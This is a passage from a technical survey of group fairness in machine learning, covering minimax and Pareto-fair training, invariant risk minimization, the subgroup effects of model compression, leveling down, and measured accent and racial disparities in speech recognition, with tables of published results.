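Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, derive the general condition. Suppose training gives each group a a weight μₐ. For two standard losses, squared error on the predicted probabilities and cross-entropy, the best predicted probability of answer y is

h(c) = Σ μₐ p(c | a) p(y | c, a) / Σ μₐ p(c | a)

Here p(c | a) is how often group a produces the contents c, and p(y | c, a) is the probability that y is the right answer when it does. The original formula uses the model's input, but the layer's contents can replace it because they are g's only input.

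The formula is a weighted average of the groups' own best predictions. If p(y | c, a) is the same for every group, the weights cancel and one predictor is best for all groups, so the frontier is a single point. If the predictions differ for contents that both groups produce, the average lies between them, and at least one group does worse than it would with its own predictor. For "pin" and "pen", the probability of "pen" is 0 in one group and 0.6 in the other. Equal weights give 0.3, which is wrong for both groups.

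This result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. With little data or a very simple model, improving results for one group can worsen them for another, even when the groups share a rule. Groups that share a rule can also have different error rates, because one group's cases may be harder. When performance is measured by error rate, a disagreement about probabilities matters only if it changes the most likely answer. If merged speakers meant "pen" 45% of the time, always writing "pin" would be best for both groups, and merged speakers would still have a 45% error rate.

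The frontier also shrinks toward a single point when the contents reveal which group a case belongs to, as the dialect marker does. Training a separate model for each group has the same effect. However, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that a single model lets a small group benefit from data on related groups. The law may also forbid using group membership as an input. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) notes that using protected attributes for prediction is illegal in areas such as credit and insurance.

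### Choosing a point on the frontier

When groups compete, someone has to decide how much loss to one group is acceptable for a gain to another. Minimax fairness, like group DRO, selects the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Martinez and colleagues also require the model to lie on the frontier, where no group's loss can be lowered without raising another's. They prove that for convex losses and a flexible enough class of models, every point on the frontier minimizes some weighted average of the group losses. Their algorithm searches for the weights that produce the minimax model, which then makes predictions without group labels.

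One test of the minimax model was predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups formed by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Training to minimize average error gave 89.5% accuracy overall and 19.0% in the worst group. The minimax model raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6%, but its overall accuracy was 76.2%. Giving each group equal weight in training gave 66.8% in the worst group and 79.4% overall. The tradeoff was much smaller when predicting income from census data, with men and women as the groups. For logistic regression, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.0% for men and fell from 92.3% to 91.9% for women, changes about as large as the variation between runs.

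The group definitions help explain the difference. The hospital groups include the outcome itself, so two patients with equally ambiguous notes can belong to groups that require opposite answers. The shared rule then holds only where the notes settle the outcome. Waterbirds has the same problem because its groups combine the answer with the background. When a photograph of a bird on land is too blurry to identify, the waterbird and landbird groups require opposite answers, which may explain part of the average accuracy lost with group DRO.

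Diana and colleagues treat the problem as a repeated game. In each round, a learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error, and a regulator adjusts the group weights with the same kind of exponential update as group DRO. The final predictor picks at random among the models from all rounds. With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds bring the worst group's error within ε of the best possible value. For four groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds.

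In the pin/pen example, the learner always writes "pin" when the merged group's weight is below five-sixths and "pen" when it is above. Neither rule alone gets the worst group's error below 60%, but choosing between them at random with equal probability lowers it to 50%. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the exact optimum in each round. This is feasible for linear regression but generally not for minimizing the number of classification errors, so the method is a heuristic for classification.

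Few people would accept a 50% average error to lower one group's error from 60% to 50%. Diana and colleagues therefore offer a version that minimizes average error subject to a cap on every group's error. In the pin/pen example, a cap of 55% gives an average error of 28%. They also tested this version on Florida arrest records, predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. There, the cap applied to false alarms. Overall error was 44% when no group was allowed any false alarms, and 39% when each group was allowed a false alarm rate of up to 5%.

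Another objection is that a group whose cases are inherently hard can determine the whole solution. Merged speakers can't get below 40% error from phonemes alone. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) instead measures how far each group has moved from a baseline error toward its own best achievable error, and maximizes the smallest of these fractions. If the baseline is getting every word wrong, the best choice in the pin/pen example is to write "pen" a quarter of the time, though a different baseline would give a different answer. Each group then gets 75% of its possible improvement, with errors of 55% for merged speakers and 25% for the others. The average error is 28%, far above the 6% of the simplest rule.

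Minimax fairness also depends on correct labels. Martinez and colleagues restrict their method to labels that discrimination has not affected, since a model can't serve a group well by reproducing biased judgments about it. Minimax solutions can also differ in their errors for the other groups, and *Lexicographically Fair Learning* notes that most earlier work didn't specify how to choose among them.

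### Training a model to find a shared rule

A named layer satisfies the shared rule only if its designers choose suitable units. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn suitable features instead, in effect by making the shared rule a training constraint. It takes data from several environments, such as photographs from different places, and looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment.

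*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) shows why that constraint can be too weak. In its simplest example, the core feature is 0 or 1 and fully determines the answer, while the spurious feature usually matches the core feature. A classifier that weights the core feature 1 and the spurious feature 0.9 makes no mistakes in any training environment, so it passes the invariance test. But it can fail if the spurious feature takes the value 2 in a new environment.

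Ahuja and colleagues' remedy adds an information bottleneck, a form of compression that selects the representation carrying the least information among those that predict well. If the core and spurious features match 90% of the time, keeping both takes about 1.47 bits, while keeping either one alone takes 1 bit. The method keeps the core feature because predicting from the spurious one leads to errors. In practice, the method penalizes the variance of the learned features, which is easier to compute than information.

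They prove that this works for linear classification when the core features fully determine the answer apart from random label noise, and the spurious features are a linear function of the core features plus noise. Every core-feature value in the new environments must also have appeared in training. Otherwise no algorithm can guarantee success, because several rules fit the training data but give different answers elsewhere. The robots with unfamiliar feet posed a similar problem. When the core features only partly determine the answer, the guarantee covers linear regression and requires more than twice as many environments as input dimensions.

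Their experiments compared the two ideas separately and together:

| Test accuracy | Average-error training | Invariance only | Compression only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, shape determines the label | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Colored digits, noisy labels | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| Everyday objects (COCO) | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

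Compression helped most when the core feature determined the answer, and invariance helped most when it did not. On the photographs, combining the two did worse than compression alone.

The preference for less information becomes harmful when the cue is simpler than the core feature. Deng and Jia (2022) give an example in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, where the core feature takes six values and the cue takes two in each environment. The cue predicts every training label, so the combined method can keep it and discard the core feature. The method then has zero training error but 100% error in a new environment where the cue reverses. A narrow layer could keep the background instead of the bird for the same reason. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) describes a related dilemma,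 in which a tight bottleneck discards subtle but useful features and a loose one lets noise through.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that in a linear setting IRM recovers the ideal predictor only if there are more training environments than dimensions of changeable features. With fewer, a predictor that uses only the changeable features can have lower training loss than the ideal one. Images have many changeable features, but data sets usually have only a few environments. In the nonlinear case, IRM can fail almost completely when the test environments differ enough from the training ones. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that even in very simple problems the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances and do worse than average-error training. *Robust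 Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that the practical version's penalty can stay small for a spurious feature when the training environments resemble one another. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that criticisms of this penalty apply to their method too.

Even a perfect invariant predictor can lower average performance, because dropping a cue hurts the groups where it helps whenever the core features leave the label uncertain.

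### Shrinking a network

Pruning removes weights or whole layers from a trained network so that it takes less computation to run, and quantization stores the weights with fewer digits. Researchers call both methods compression, but the methods shrink the network rather than limit the information in one layer. They are relevant because they constrain a model without any instruction to protect rare groups, and average performance can stay good while performance on those groups falls.

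*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reported that pruning and quantization barely changed the overall accuracy of image classifiers, and that the losses were concentrated in rare kinds of examples. Strong pruning affected classes far more unequally than quantization did. A 2020 study by Hooker and colleagues found that small changes in overall accuracy could hide large increases in error on underrepresented examples.

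In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) studied a speech recognition system that connects a speech encoder to a language model through a small projector. They removed layers from the top of the 32-layer encoder, retrained the projector each time, and measured errors on 26,417 English recordings. The table gives the average word error rate (substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by words spoken) and the rate for each of the two groups they tracked.

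| Layers removed | Average | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

After two layers were removed, average error fell slightly, but Black speakers were the only one of seven ethnic groups with a statistically significant rise in error. Anyone choosing a model by average error would have accepted this one. With two smaller encoders, the first cut raised average error by 10.8 and 2.3 points, so the damage was visible in the average. On a different English data set, average error rose from the first cut, and the error ratio between speakers with Indian or South Asian accents and US speakers stayed near 1.4. Kolluri and colleagues trained each model only once, so the half-point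 improvement in the average might not recur in another run.

Studies of language models don't support a general rule that rare cases suffer most. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with eight to nine billion parameters, using questions about well-known and obscure facts. The compressed models remained more accurate on well-known facts, but they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. Under one kind of pruning, that share was 23 to 40 points higher for obscure facts than for all facts together. However, the models knew few obscure facts to begin with, and lucky guesses may make up more of their correct answers on those facts.

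Averages also hid changes in bias. Under one form of quantization, a model's preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 for women, so the overall figure almost stayed the same. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found a more uniform pattern across 13 benchmarks. Quantization tended to slightly increase stereotyping and unfairness in generated text, and it sometimes reduced toxicity. Because the results depend on the model, the method and the measure, we can't use the older findings on images to predict which group a compressed language model will fail.

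### Leveling down

Leveling down makes one group worse off without helping any other, unlike a move along the Pareto frontier, where one group's loss always comes with another's gain.

Martinez and colleagues prove that a model with equal errors for all groups is never better for any group than the minimax model. In Diana and colleagues' experiments on Florida arrest records, the minimax model had an error of about 32.5% for its worst group and as low as 29.5% for others, while a method that forced equal errors gave every group 38% to 39%. On their bicycle rental data, with the seasons as groups, the only effect of equalizing errors was to raise them for autumn and winter. Both comparisons use training data, so they show how each objective affects the fit rather than how well the models would do on new cases.

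A ratio of error rates can hide leveling down, as a gap can, because neither reflects how high the error rates are. In the speech system above, removing eight layers slightly improved the ratio but nearly doubled both groups' error rates. With the smallest encoder, the ratio fell from 2.03 to 1.13 while Black speakers' error rate rose to 2.85 times its original value. In the large model, the gap between age groups narrowed only because the oldest speakers' error rate, the highest at the start, rose most slowly. Wu and colleagues found the extreme case in language models, where the strongest compression largely closed the gap between well-known and obscure facts because the models got almost everything wrong.

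A ratio of error rates can also make an improvement look harmful. When Kolluri and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights in the language model, the unpruned system's average error fell from 21.6% to 17.7%, and error fell for every group. The ratio of Black speakers' error to Asian speakers' error still rose from 1.99 to 2.20, because error fell proportionally more for Asian speakers.

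Leveling down makes groups more equal without directly helping any of them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept it only for someone who values equality above everything else, or when it brings indirect benefits, such as better opportunities later. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a floor for each group, set by how well the group would do without any fairness requirement. This floor prevents leveling down, but it also prevents helping one group by pushing another below its floor. It would rule out the minimax model for intensive care, whose large gain for the worst group came with losses for others.

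## Is the layer computed equally well for everyone? Evidence from speech recognition

In the pin/pen example, the phoneme layer recorded every speaker's sounds correctly. Real layers make mistakes, and they may make more for some groups than for others. Equal encoding, the last of the five conditions, requires the model to compute the layer about equally well for every group. Speech recognition is a good place to test this condition because researchers have measured its errors by accent, race and age for years.

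### From sound to words

A recognizer computes a phoneme layer by using an encoder to turn each short slice of the recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a classifier to map the embeddings to phonemes. The phonemes are then turned into words by g. Many current systems go straight from the encoder to text, but their encoders still have to distinguish sounds, so their errors are relevant here too.

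Word error rate is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. It can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words. Phoneme error rate uses the same formula with phonemes in place of words.

Word error rate and phoneme error rate both depend on the reference transcript. Suppose someone says "they walking too fast", which is regular grammar in African American English, and the system writes "they are walking too fast". Against a verbatim transcript, the system has inserted one word into an utterance of four, so its word error rate is 25% even if the encoder recognized every sound. If someone says "test" without the final t and a phoneme recognizer outputs exactly the three phonemes spoken, its phoneme error rate is 0% against a transcript of the actual sounds and 25% against the dictionary pronunciation.

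### A gap that newer systems have not closed

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five commercial systems on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large on identical phrases spoken by both groups, as Mojarad and Tang (2026) recount in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*. Koenecke and colleagues traced it mainly to the acoustic models, the components that interpret sound. When the words are the same, the component that predicts likely word sequences has the same task for both groups, so the difference must come from the pronunciation, the rhythm or the recording. This points to a failure of equal encoding.

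Those systems are now old, so *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English that none of the developers had used for evaluation. For each dataset, it measured the gap in word error rate between a standard accent (mainstream US or southern British English) and the accent with the highest average error. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets, and on one of those it widened again with the four newest systems.

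When newer systems did worse than older ones, the gap was also larger for accents outside the mainstream. One dataset contains recordings of people reading short sentences, including speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. When a later system did worse than an earlier one on the Nkore speakers, the average gap was 14.1 points, against 2.7 points for US speakers. Meta's MMS, built to cover over a thousand languages, had an error rate 65 points higher on the Nkore speakers than a version of OpenAI's Whisper that preceded it. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' reports accounted for accent diversity, so developers could easily miss a setback on a minority accent.

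The study picks the worst accent from the same results it uses to measure the gap, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it would for an accent picked beforehand. Most of the accents are those of people who speak English as a second language, and none of the datasets covers African American English, so the study does not directly update the 2020 result.

### The same words in different voices

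Synthetic speech allows a stricter version of the identical-phrase check. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) had one text-to-speech program speak 120 sentences in 24 voices that varied by gender, age and accent, and asked two commercial speech assistants questions about the sentences. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Because the sentences were the same, the voices caused the difference, although part of it may reflect how well the program imitates each accent.

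In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the 2022 versions of four commercial systems on real speakers from Washington State, who read single words in the sentence "write ___ today". The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Chicano speakers. They link many of the errors to vowels, such as the vowels of speakers who pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, and attribute the bias mainly to acoustic modeling and not to vocabulary or grammar. But everyone read the same words in the same sentence, so the design can't show whether differences in vocabulary or grammar also contribute to the bias.

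### Auditing two phoneme recognizers

These studies measure complete systems. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested the layer itself in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, which audits two models that output phonemes, WhisperIPA and ZIPA. An accent changes some phonemes into similar ones without making speech wrong, so they scored each output twice. The strict score counts every mismatch, while the soft score ignores substitutions between similar sounds, such as a "d" for the first sound of "this". The ignored substitutions come from 62 classes of interchangeable sounds that apply in every language and 90 more pairs that apply only in particular languages.

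The clearest gaps were in a set of voice commands recorded in clean conditions by speakers from six regions of the United States and non-native speakers from Latin America and Asia. For each non-native group, the table gives the average difference in phoneme error rate from the six regional groups, in points.

| Group | Recognizer | Strict gap | Soft gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American speakers | ZIPA | 6.9 | 4.4 |
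| Latin American speakers | WhisperIPA | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Asian speakers | ZIPA | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Asian speakers | WhisperIPA | 5.9 | 3.6 |

Scoring that forgave confusions between similar sounds reduced each gap by a third to a half. In a second dataset, of conversations in many English accents, ZIPA's error rate was 7.4 points higher for Black speakers than for white speakers on the strict score and 5.4 points higher on the soft one. Each ethnic group in that dataset had only 6 to 23 speakers.

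A more basic weakness of the audit is that Saha and colleagues had no record of the sounds people actually made, so they used a program to generate the reference phonemes from the written transcript. Such programs produce standard pronunciations, so a recognizer that captured an accent accurately would score worse than one that ignored it. Soft scoring corrects only part of this because it forgives substitutions but not deletions, such as the missing t in "tes'". We therefore cannot tell from the audit whether the gaps arise because the recognizers work less well for some speakers or only because those speakers depart further from dictionary pronunciations.

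Scott and colleagues, by contrast, had linguists' hand transcriptions of their speakers, but the commercial systems output only words, so the researchers had to look up each word's phonemes in a dictionary. A direct test of equal encoding would need both the recognizer's own phonemes and hand transcriptions for every group, and neither study has both.

Even a perfectly faithful layer would not be enough. If the layer correctly contains "tes'" for one speaker and "test" for another, g has to be able to map both to the same word. The difficulty is then in the shared rule rather than in equal encoding, as it was with "pin" and "pen".

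### Shifted sounds or scattered sounds

An encoder can make systematic or random errors on a group's speech. With systematic error, the group's phonemes cluster in a different place, so its "e" falls in the region the classifier assigns to another vowel. With random error, the phonemes center on the right place but scatter more widely, so more of them land on the wrong side of a boundary. Training the classifier on more of the group's speech can correct a systematic shift by moving the boundaries, but moving them can't undo the scatter.

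Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition*, looked for both in six speech encoders, using the same voice-command recordings as the audit. They froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers to identify phonemes from its embeddings. They trained one version on a single group, such as children, and the other on the same total number of speakers, balanced across groups. If a group's phonemes were in a different part of the embedding space, a classifier trained only on that group should identify them more accurately.

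Training a classifier on a group's own speech helped only sometimes. Native, Latin American and Asian speakers did slightly better with classifiers trained on their own group at many encoder layers, mostly early ones, though the gain was not significant in every model. Children and African American speakers did no better with classifiers trained on their own groups. In the later layers, where phonemes are recognized most accurately, the same groups did best regardless of which group's speech the classifier was trained on.

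Herron and colleagues measured scatter directly by taking 30 examples of a phoneme from one speaker and computing each example's distance to its three nearest neighbors. The distances were larger for children than for adults and larger for African American speakers than for white speakers. In the final layers, they were also larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Phonemes with more scatter were also harder to classify. The researchers conclude that both kinds of error exist and that random error is probably the greater obstacle.

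They then tried using adversarial training to make the encoder's final layers discard speaker identity. This changed neither the scatter nor the benefit of group-specific classifiers. That fits their diagnosis, because removing speaker identity could correct a shift between groups but doesn't train the encoder to represent anyone's sounds more precisely.

Some of the scatter may be measurement error. A program marked where each phoneme begins and ends, and if it is less accurate for some groups, their embeddings will look noisier than they are. Only 98 of the 951 speakers had an ethnicity label, so the results for African American speakers are based on few people.

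### Errors that better phonemes would not fix

The identical-phrase check can't detect errors that come from grammar. White speakers would seldom say "they walking too fast", so such a phrase would rarely find a match. Mojarad and Tang measured these errors separately in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers of African American English. They compared two features of the dialect. The null copula omits "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Consonant cluster reduction changes the sound of a word without removing it, as in "tes'" for "test".

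The table gives the increase in word error rate, in points, associated with each feature for five publicly available systems. The estimates control for speaker, age and gender.

| System | Overall word error rate | Missing "is" or "are" | Reduced cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, trained on 250 hours | 56.4% | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| Kaldi, trained on 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
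| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| Whisper, smallest English model | 28.5% | 11.7 | 2.7 |

In every system, the missing verb raised error far more than reduced clusters did. The effects of reduced clusters were small and mostly fragile. When each utterance was counted once, only the large wav2vec 2.0 model still showed a reliable increase in error from them. Cluster reduction did make all five systems less likely to get the affected word right. When both features occurred in one utterance, their effects were additive. Larger models and more training data lowered overall error but did not shrink the added error from the missing verb, which was higher in the larger version of both Kaldi and wav2vec 2.0.

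Inserting one word into an eight-word utterance adds 12.5 points to its word error rate, so systems that often write the standard "is" or "are" where a speaker omits it could produce penalties of this size. Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the systems wrote in those places, and the utterances may contain other dialect features that cause errors. To the extent that insertion is the cause, a phoneme layer can't fix it. Even a perfect layer would contain no "are", because the speaker didn't say it, and the error comes from the word sequences the model has learned are likely. The wav2vec 2.0 systems show the penalty too, although they have no separate language model. Their encoders may have learned typical word sequences from the training speech.

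### Deleting the accent

If a model performs worse for some accents, one idea is to hide the accent from it. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, tried this on the base wav2vec 2.0 model with speakers of five accents, labeled African, Bermudian, Indian, Malaysian and US. Parekh found eight directions in the third layer's embeddings that distinguish the accents and then halved each embedding's component along them:

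e′ = e − 0.5 × UUᵀe

Here e is the embedding and UUᵀe is its component along the accent directions. A simple classifier could still identify the accent 93.1% of the time, down from 97.3%.

The gap between the best- and worst-served accents did not shrink. It rose from 25.3 to 26.2 points on audio that Parekh had deliberately distorted to cause errors. The rise is weak evidence of harm, since the paper elsewhere reports a starting gap of 25.9 points on this kind of audio, and it gives no figure for undistorted audio after the change. The intervention was also mild, as the classifier's 93.1% shows. Parekh's explanation is that the directions that reveal an accent also help to tell phonemes apart. Accents consist largely of differences in how people pronounce phonemes, so one measurement of a vowel can carry information about both.

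Shamsaie and Modarressi measure this overlap by comparing the eight directions in an encoder's embeddings that best distinguish the sentences with the eight that best distinguish the voices. Their measure, Λ, is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets. It is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. For Whisper large-v3 it is 0.51.

Now suppose a linear readout, a simple version of g, uses the content directions, and two groups say the same sentences. Disparity here means how far the readout's average output moves from one group to the other. The theorem puts a floor under its mean square:

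mean squared disparity ≥ ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

ρ² is the share of the readout that lies in the content directions, δ is the distance between the two groups' average embeddings, and m is the number of directions in each set, which is 8. The reasoning is short. A content direction picked at random has, on average, a share Λ of its squared length inside the voice directions, and the difference between the groups spreads over m of those. With ρ = 0.9, Whisper's typical disparity is at least √(0.81 × 0.51 / 8) ≈ 0.23 times the distance between the groups.

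Under the theorem's assumptions, Λ is also the share of the content signal that lies within the voice directions, so deleting them would remove about half of Whisper's content signal and a third of the large wav2vec 2.0 model's. Keeping the voice directions makes exclusion fail, so g's output varies with the speaker's group, while deleting them makes coverage fail, so g loses part of the information that distinguishes words. This loss probably reduces accuracy most for accents that a recognizer already handles poorly.

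The theorem concerns movement in a readout's output, which causes a wrong word only if it crosses a decision boundary, so it proves less than the word "disparity" suggests. It also averages over randomly chosen readouts, whereas training can find one that avoids the voice directions. A companion result covers every readout close enough to the content direction that overlaps most with a voice direction, but it assumes that the groups differ exactly along that voice direction. Across ten encoders, Λ correlated at 0.93 with measured disparity. A high correlation is likely because the measured disparity averages over readouts and group differences much as the theorem does, though the paper presents the correlation as an empirical finding.

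Separating the two kinds of information may avoid the conflict. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained a small add-on module to keep content, voice and speaking style, with a penalty on overlap between their directions and batches balanced across voices. With WavLM, another speech encoder, Λ fell from 0.29 to 0.08. On real recordings of accented conversation, word error rate fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served accent and from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served one, which narrowed the gap from 12.6 to 8.6 points. No accent got worse. Without the overlap penalty, the gap narrowed only to 10.4 points, so about half of the reduction came from the rest of the training. The training data also included parts of the labeled collections from which the tests were drawn, which may have helped.

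The two accounts of the encoder do not fully agree. Herron and colleagues interpret their results as supporting earlier findings that speaker and phoneme information lie in nearly perpendicular directions. If so, deleting speaker information would reduce coverage only slightly, but it would not reduce scatter either. Both accounts could be right about their own material, because one study measured the embeddings of individual phonemes and the other measured averages over whole sentences.

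### What a noisier layer does to g

Random error in the layer also changes what g learns. Let c be the true value of a unit with variance σ_c². The layer supplies c + u, where u is noise with variance σ_u² that is unrelated to c. If the answer is β × c, a least-squares fit with plenty of data gives the unit this weight:

learned weight = β × σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_u²)

Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation. With noise as strong as the signal, the weight is half its true value.

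In this example with invented numbers, β and σ_c² are both 1. The noise variance σ_u² is 0.1 for a common group with 90% of the cases and 1 for a rare group whose sounds the encoder recognizes less reliably. A weight w gives a squared error of (1 − w)² + w²σ_u², and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| How g gets its weight | Weight | Common group | Rare group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
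| Training on the true values | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Average-error training on the layer's values | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A separate weight for each group | 0.91 and 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Average-error training, noise variance 0.1 for both groups | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Independently trained concept bottleneck models train g on the true values, which here leaves the rare group no better off than a constant guess would. Training on average error shrinks the weight, but mostly to suit the common group. Group DRO lowers the rare group's error from 0.73 to 0.50 but nearly triples the common group's. Although the true relationship is identical for both groups, unequal encoding makes the best weight on the measured value 0.91 for the common group and 0.50 for the rare one, so no single weight is best for both. Giving each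 group its own weight helps the rare group without hurting the common one, but the rare group's error can't fall below 0.50 unless the layer improves or g gets other information.

Noise also makes g rely more on other cues. Suppose g can use a second input whose correlation with c is 0.8. If the layer were exact, the least-squares weight on that input would be zero. The weight is 0.17 when the noise variance is 0.1, and 0.59 when it is 1, which is more than twice the weight on the layer's own unit. In speech, the second input could be the surrounding words. A recognizer with an unreliable record of someone's sounds would then rely more on what people usually say, and for a speaker whose grammar differs from the usual, that may add errors of the kind that Mojarad and Tang measured.

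The formula also makes the two features harder to compare. People checked every missing "is" and "are" by hand, but a program decided which consonant clusters were reduced. It agreed with one human annotator on 64% of clusters and with another on 41%, and the annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. Noise in a measured feature shrinks its estimated effect. If 80% of the clusters coded as reduced and 40% of those coded as intact were really reduced, a true effect of 8 points would be measured as 3.2. The missing verb may still matter more, but the difference between the two effects is probably smaller than the one in the table.

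### Other explanations for a gap

Groups in a dataset can differ in more than their voices, so a gap in error rates does not prove unequal encoding. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, list the usual confounds and examine them by testing three recognizers on Fair-speech, a set of spoken commands from 593 people. In the raw results, the word error rate was about twice as high for men as for women. It was also higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group, which has no obvious phonetic explanation.

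Men in the dataset are far more likely than women to be African American. When the researchers compared only groups that matched on every other label, the differences by gender and age disappeared, but all three recognizers still did worse on Black speakers. In the raw data, native speakers of English also seemed harder to recognize than many non-native speakers. When the researchers separated native speakers by ethnicity, only Black native speakers were harder to recognize.

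By the same guidance, the 2020 study of commercial systems has flaws. Koenecke and colleagues balanced the Black and white samples by age and by gender, but not by the two together. Black speakers from Rochester, New York, had error rates comparable to those of white speakers, so grouping speakers only by race misses differences that may come from regional dialect.

Herron and colleagues also recommend averaging each speaker's recordings before averaging the group, since one talkative person can otherwise dominate, and they estimate how many speakers a comparison needs:

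n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of speakers per group, σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and δ is the difference to detect. The two z values set the risks of a false alarm and of a miss. With a standard deviation of 15 points and conventional risks, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 35 speakers per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 140. More recordings per speaker help only up to a point, because speakers differ from one another however precisely each is measured. Scott and colleagues had four speakers per group, and the phoneme audit had well below 35 in each ethnic group.

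Two of the recommended steps are a problem for anyone studying the worst-served group. The researchers removed speakers with extreme error rates, on the grounds that these reflect individual peculiarities, and they dropped recordings with heavy background noise. Dropping noisy recordings isolates the encoder's response to a voice, but noise is more common in recordings of people with low socioeconomic status, so this step also hides errors they would encounter in ordinary use.

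## Phoneme layers, audio compression and worst-group training in speech recognition

To reduce differences in error rates between groups, some speech recognition researchers have put phonemes between the speech encoder and the component that produces the text, some have varied how much audio detail the model keeps, and others have changed which errors count most during training.

### Recognizing phonemes first

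A phoneme layer between a speech encoder and a large language model splits recognition into two steps, from the sound x to a phoneme sequence h and from h to the text y:

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) × p(y | h)

The sum runs over all possible phoneme sequences. *LLM-based phoneme-to-grapheme for phoneme-based speech recognition* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model for the second step. The paper assumes that the text depends on the sound only through the phonemes, which is another form of the coverage condition.

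Keeping several phoneme guesses makes one wrong phoneme less likely to cause a wrong word. In an invented example, someone says "write it with a pen", and the phoneme recognizer gives a probability of 0.6 to the sounds of "pin" and 0.4 to those of "pen". Given the sounds of "pin", the language model writes "pin" with probability 0.7 and "pen" with probability 0.3. Given the sounds of "pen", it writes "pen" with probability 0.95. A system that keeps only the top phoneme guess will write "pin". A system that weights both guesses by their probabilities gives "pen" a total of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.56, so it writes "pen".

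Ma and colleagues measured the benefit on Polish, with 130 hours of training speech. The word error rate was 5.7% when they trained on a single guess and 4.0% when they trained on 8 guesses drawn at random from the 32 most likely. Training on all 32 at once raised it to 16.6%, which they attribute to excess noise. With only 20 hours of speech, the phoneme-based system did worse on Polish and German than an encoder fine-tuned to output pieces of words directly.

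### Phonemes against a learned connection

In April 2026, Li and colleagues compared phonemes with a learned projector. They trained the language model on eight sampled phoneme guesses per recording. They tested both approaches on Tatar, with 20 hours of training speech, and on English audiobooks, with 960 hours. The English figures below are for the harder of two test sets.

| Language | Encoder | Projector | Phonemes |
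|---|---|---|---|
| Tatar | Pretrained on phonemes in ten languages | 33.58% | 17.44% |
| English | No phoneme training | 7.66% | not applicable |
| English | Fine-tuned on single phonemes | 7.02% | 7.56% |
| English | Fine-tuned on groups of phonemes | 6.79% | 6.75% |

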